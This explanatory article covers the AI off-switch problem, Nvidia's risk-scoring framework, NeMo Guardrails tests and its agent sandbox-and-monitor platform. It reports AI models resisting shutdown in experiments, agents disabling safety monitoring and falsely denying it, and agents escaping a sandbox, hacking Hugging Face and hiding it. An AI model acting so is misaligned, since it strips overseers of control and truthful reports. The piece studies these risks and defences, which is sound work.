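The organisers of the Black Hat panel explained why they wanted it. Black Hat's *AI Safety and You* (2024), the session abstract, says that AI safety seems to have "little relevance unless you think AI will wipe out humanity". Goodchild (2024), in *Ensuring AI Safety While Balancing Innovation*, quotes the panel's organiser, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, as regretting that people had "lumped" the subject in with existential risk. Hamiel also said that companies cannot blame a model's maker for faults in products they deliver to customers, which partly answers the question of responsibility Pope left open in the law professor's case.

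### Can people just unplug it?

Existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction, or of permanent damage to humanity's future on a similar scale. On the podcast, Pope instead applied "existential threat" to the family of the man in Detroit, because the technology had threatened their existence as a family. She told Techopedia that people who face biased AI now would call it "the real existential threat".

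She also said she never understood how AI could threaten humanity, when people can simply "unplug the computer and turn off the AI."

The first of these views does not depend on the second. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of catastrophe, agrees that AI is already harming people, and his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the amplification of discrimination among those harms. One can believe that Detroit should fix its use of facial recognition immediately and still worry about what more capable systems may do in ten years.

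The idea of unplugging a dangerous machine is older than the field of AI. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The standard reply is that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

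Russell and three co-authors examined this reasoning with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An imaginary robot can act at once and bypass human control, propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what benefits the person, but it may be unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot calculates a 60% chance that the person will gain 10 points from an action and a 40% chance that the person will lose 10 points. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the person can tell good actions from bad and will stop only the bad ones, waiting is worth 6 points, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. Now suppose it calculates that the action is certainly worth 10 points, and that the person presses the switch by mistake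 one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 points and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The model implies that a system is more likely to accept being switched off if its developers leave it uncertain about what people want and the people in charge make reasonably good decisions. It does not imply that every AI will resist shutdown, or assume that the robot is conscious or afraid of death. A program can calculate that a disabled switch leads to a higher score without thinking or feeling anything, so Pope's objection to describing machines in human terms does not rebut the model.

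Philosophy offers better support for Pope's doubt. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls the possibility of shutting AI down "a natural objection" to fears of catastrophe and argues that the usual replies need more assumptions and evidence. Staying on may help a system achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, so a system pursuing them would have reason to let people prevent it.

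Thorstad also finds the experiments less alarming than they appear. In one, researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models carried on in 88% to 95% of cases. A direct instruction to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 2% or less in two of them but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the original behaviour may have come from unclear instructions, and nothing serious was at stake in the task.

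Later evidence is more worrying but not conclusive. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write, in simulated situations where serving the user meant accepting their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse that outcome in 26% of cases. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so high rates of resistance are clearly not inevitable. Like Pope, Zhang and colleagues are wary of words such as "thinks", and they define self-preservation by what an agent does, without making claims about its intent. The tests were simulations, and they don't show that an agent could keep running if its operators cut the power.

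ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's account of agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work, including one that then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation". The episode shows that people may not know when to unplug an AI, because they rely on monitoring to detect problems. It does not prove that unplugging would fail, since these agents did not resist shutdown. It also counts against Pope's remark on the podcast that machines "can only do what we asked them to do", unless interpreting routine instructions loosely counts as doing what somebody asked.

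OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which stopping an AI worked. The company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. Staff noticed the failures, had control of the model and were willing to stop using it.

Those conditions may not always hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* raises the possibility that an AI could persuade its overseers to leave it running. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its scenario assumes an AI much more persuasive than an ordinary customer service chatbot needs to be. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Bengio recommended that governments require a secure off switch that a regulator could trigger. If he is right, people have to build and protect the means of unplugging an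 AI in advance.

Pope's own example shows why an off switch is not enough. Detroit's police could have stopped using facial recognition at any time, but they did not do so before arresting the wrong man.

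## Guardrails in Nvidia's risk framework and for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 Pope called for safety measures that match the level of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien, 2025) sets out a method for doing that. It describes how Nvidia scores the risks of its AI products and chooses safeguards for them, and it applies from August 2025. The document is written in the company's voice, as "we", so readers can't tell which parts reflect Pope's own views.

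### Sorting products by risk

The assessment has two stages. In the first, while a product is still in design, Nvidia rates its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy from 1 to 5. The highest rating becomes the product's risk category.

If Nvidia rated a bank's chatbot this way, financial services and text generation would each get a 2, and the model's autonomy would get a 1 because it only answers requests. The chatbot would fall into category 2, so engineers would need only to document their test results. If the bank let the same model move customers' money without human approval, its autonomy rating and category would both rise to 5. A product in category 5 needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

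Ordinary safeguards do not lower the category. Simkin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's perception software, which stays in category 3 even if its perception is perfect. However, narrowing a product's use can lower its category. A model can move from category 5 to 4 if Nvidia tests it for a well-defined purpose and then technically restricts it to the tested conditions. A topical rail might provide such a restriction, but it would have to be very reliable, because a customer who gets the chatbot to leave its subject also takes it outside those conditions.

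### A score from 1 to 64

In the second stage, staff list the hazards of a product and score each one with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that lasts longer, arrives faster, or is harder to detect or predict. Scores therefore range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

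A hazard that is frequent (4), permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and hidden but fairly predictable (2 + 1) scores 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. A rail that cuts the frequency from 4 to 1 reduces the score to 12 but doesn't change the severity, because any harmful reply that gets past the rail does as much damage as before. Since frequency can't fall below 1, a control that affects only frequency can remove at most three quarters of a score.

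The document includes a template that shows staff how to record an assessment. In it, hostile prompts lead a model to produce disinformation, and three controls together reduce the risk from 49 to 5. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less likely, limiting the number of requests slows its onset, and a hidden watermark makes the model's output easier to detect. The published scale cannot produce 49, because the highest possible score below 64 is 48. The number may be a slip. If the score starts at the 48 above, blocking toxic prompts brings it to 12, the limit on requests can bring it to 1 × 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, and the watermark can bring it to 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5.

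Outsiders would struggle to check such scores because the scale does not define how often something must happen to count as "high probability". In Nvidia's 2023 tests, the moderation rails cut the share of harmful requests that got through to text-davinci-003 from 76% to 3%, but the scale does not specify whether a frequency of 3% scores a 2 or a 1. Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact number for a single risk "does not provide much insight" and consider comparisons between models and types of risk far more valuable.

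More seriously, the formula doesn't measure how bad a harm is or how many people it affects. Severity consists only of duration and speed, so a permanent and instantaneous harm gets a 4 whether it is a lost holiday photo or a death. This is a strange omission for a company that makes parts for both games and self-driving cars. The risk categories partly compensate by ranking health care and transport above entertainment, but they apply to whole products and not to particular hazards.

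Some measures unrelated to rails can also lower the score. Biased mortgage decisions of the kind Pope described might count as frequent (4), lasting but gradual (2 + 0.5), and hidden but concentrated on one group (2 + 0.5), for a score of 25. A rail on the bank's chatbot would not change any of those numbers. If the bank regularly compared its rejection rates for similar applicants, the bias would become easy to detect and the score would fall to 4 × 2.5 × 1 = 10, but the single mother who has already lost her mortgage would still need a remedy.

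### Where the rails act

Simkin and colleagues list NeMo Guardrails among the ways to make a hazard less frequent. Nvidia's launch categories described what a rail was for, but this document sorts rails by where they act:

- Input rails check the customer's message. They can reject it or alter it, for instance by masking an account number.
- Dialogue rails use canonical forms to decide what happens next, such as whether the chatbot gives a fixed refusal.
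- Retrieval rails check passages from the company's documents before the LLM receives them.
- Execution rails check what goes into and comes out of any tool the LLM uses, such as a program that looks up a balance.
- Output rails check the reply, and can block it or remove part of it.

The toolkit can now use other companies' software for many of these checks, such as Microsoft's Presidio to check for personal data and Meta's Llama Guard to check for harmful content. Rails now also apply to more than text. Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video, and their output rails block harmful scenes and blur faces.

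Simkin and colleagues recommend rails at several points so that if one fails, the others still work. They concede that risk "cannot be entirely eliminated". Extra rails help most when they have different weaknesses. A list of approved tools and an LLM that checks text are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but two LLMs that check the same text might well both miss a cleverly worded request.

The framework also does not require anyone at Nvidia to use the toolkit. Simkin and colleagues call it "infeasible" to prescribe particular controls for so many kinds of model, so engineering teams choose their own. Riskier products receive closer oversight.

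They also admit that Nvidia has fewer opportunities to reduce risk once people can download a model. This is a particular problem for NeMo Guardrails because the rails surround a model, and Nvidia, which gives away both, can't stop people from running the model without them. In the worked example, the score falls from 48 to 12 only for customers who install the rail and set it up properly.

### How outsiders rated the framework

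Nvidia's document is one of twelve that AI companies have published since a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to explain how they would manage severe risks from advanced AI. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared all twelve. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scores each document on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia scored 16%, slightly below the median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

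Nvidia's lowest score was 11%, for analysing risks, even though Stelling and colleagues called its scoring method "sophisticated". They found no apparent connection between the risk scores this method produces and any scenarios of how harm might occur. A team could give disinformation a 48 without working out who would spread it, what the model would contribute or where a guardrail could stop it. Nvidia received 14% each for identifying and treating risks.

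Nvidia's best mark was 23%, for governance, but its scores within that category varied widely. It got 75% for its system of tracking hazards, for its emergency drills and for making awareness of risk part of engineers' daily work. It got zero for internal audit, outside auditors and board oversight.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed other gaps in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and nine state conditions for halting a model's release. Nvidia does neither, though it is among the eight that give conditions for halting development. Simkin and colleagues say that Nvidia can consider withdrawing or deleting a model as a last resort, but they set no level of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards,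 at which the company must hold a product back. A team that reduces a hazard's score from 48 to 12 therefore has no published standard for judging whether 12 is low enough.

Stelling and colleagues based the SaferAI percentages on written commitments, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly. They also set a deliberately high standard. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it graded, from the Abu Dhabi company G42, which came third.

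Simkin and colleagues state that frontier models "are not currently under development" at Nvidia. If so, it is reasonable for the company to have done less than Anthropic or OpenAI to prepare for models that could help somebody build a biological weapon. But this defence depends heavily on their definition of a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. A company that always stayed a few months behind the leader would never develop such a model, yet its products might still be capable of helping with a cyberattack.

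Nvidia has also promised to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if the model shows frontier capabilities before release. Staff need a threshold to tell when a model has reached that level. The defence also doesn't explain the zeros for auditing, because auditors could examine how Nvidia assesses the products it already sells.

### Small models as filters

The 2023 toolkit mostly used a general-purpose LLM to check messages and replies. In January 2025 NVIDIA released three smaller models for this work, one each for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. It trained the content safety model on a public dataset of more than 35,000 human-labelled examples. Small models are cheaper and faster to run than large ones, which partly addresses the complaint about cost and delay.

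Nvidia said users of the toolkit included the telecoms software company Amdocs, the retailer Lowe's and Cerence AI, which makes voice assistants for cars. An executive at Cerence said in the announcement that the toolkit helped the company provide "hallucination-free responses", but Nvidia has published no test that supports a claim that strong.

NVIDIA advertises that five parallel rails add a half-second delay and increase policy compliance by 1.5 times. Policy compliance is the share of conversations in which a chatbot follows its owner's rules. The same advertisement also puts the increase at 1.4 times. Neither figure is very informative without the starting compliance rate. Compliance can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by half only if the chatbot started at 67% or lower.

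Nvidia has published a more informative test, which includes rates, in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. The test used a chatbot built on a Meta model, which used a company's documents to answer questions. Nvidia ran 215 conversations of its own through the chatbot and added the new filters one at a time.

| Rails | Violations detected | Average delay |
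|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content safety | 83% | 1.29 seconds |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

This is an improvement of about a third, not a half, but the advertised ratio understates the change because the share of violations that the system missed fell from 25% to about 1%. The guardrails added roughly half a second of delay. Of the three, the topic filter made the largest difference, as one would expect if the Meta model had been trained to refuse dangerous requests but not questions outside this company's business.

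The test still favours the product. Nvidia chose the conversations, and an LLM did much of the judging, though Nvidia recommends that people check the LLM's judgments. Nvidia did not report how many legitimate questions the filters refused. A bank would need that number to decide whether 98.9% was good, because a chatbot that refused everything would detect every violation.

### Limiting what agents can do

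By 2026 many companies were letting AI agents work for hours with little supervision, and the agents' failures were different in kind from rude or false replies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and reached the open internet. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that, to complete the test, about 700 agents had then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

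Nvidia responded on 28 September with the Open Agent Safety Platform, a design that combines software with the company's own hardware. NVIDIA (2026) describes two main parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell, which is open source, runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off space on the computer, and enforces rules about what the agent may access. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate chip. In Nvidia's largest systems, that chip sits on the only route between the agent's machine and the model, so the agent can't bypass it. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), Sentry can isolate a suspicious agent within milliseconds.

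In 2024 Pope said that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. Sentry is an attempt to build in advance a way to shut off an agent, and to put it where the agent can't easily reach it. Pope is not one of the four Nvidia employees who wrote the post about the platform, and they do not mention her.

TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the platform could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's agents had already escaped one sandbox, so another sandbox alone is not much reassurance. The separate watchdog is more promising, because an agent that takes over its own machine would still have to get past a different machine. But somebody has to write the watchdog's rules, and rules that are too loose would let an attack through. Cohen similarly warned in 2023 that developers might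 draw their rails too narrowly.

The original toolkit filters text, which works well for a chatbot because a false or abusive reply does its harm when somebody reads it. An agent, however, can do harm with a short, polite and unremarkable command. Its own account of its work may not help either, since NVIDIA notes that some of the agents in recent incidents misreported what they had done. The company concludes that agent safety "requires independent security controls", and compares this to the way web browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages.

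The security rails in the 2023 toolkit, with their lists of approved services, were an early version of this idea. They have held up better than the promise of accurate answers, though they were arguably the least exciting part of the launch.

Text filters are still useful when an agent's actions are restricted. If a bank allows an agent to email customers, OpenShell can restrict it to the bank's mail server, but the agent could still send a customer a false statement about their debts, so the bank still needs to check what the email says. Hostile instructions can also reach an agent through a document or web page, and an input or retrieval rail may catch them before the agent acts. A sensible bank would use both text filters and limits on actions, and would give the agent access only to what it needs.

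Nvidia still supports using models as judges. In a press release of 1 December, it said companies could add security products whose custom models classify and govern agents' behaviour, though those models will presumably make mistakes too. The company also listed CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and others as adopters of OpenShell, which shows that businesses want such controls but does not show how well they work.

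ABC News reported that Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX were among the partners at the September launch, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on the list. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face was therefore absent. Nvidia's commercial interest is also clearer than it was in 2023, because the original toolkit ran on ordinary processors but the full safety platform needs Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has played down predictions of disaster and wants safety measures that let development continue, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Huang could be right, but a slowdown would also reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

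### Outside auditors

Newman had praised NeMo Guardrails in 2023 as an example of self-regulation. Nvidia's risk framework does not provide for outside auditors to check the company's work. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues report that G42 commits to an external audit every year, and Anthropic to a roughly annual third-party review that covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

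SaferAI gave Nvidia zero on two auditing criteria. Nvidia would meet one by committing to outside auditors, but it would need an internal audit function to meet the other. Outside auditors could confirm that staff scored each hazard and recorded the controls, but they would have no standard for judging the result, because Nvidia's 2025 framework sets no limit on residual risk.
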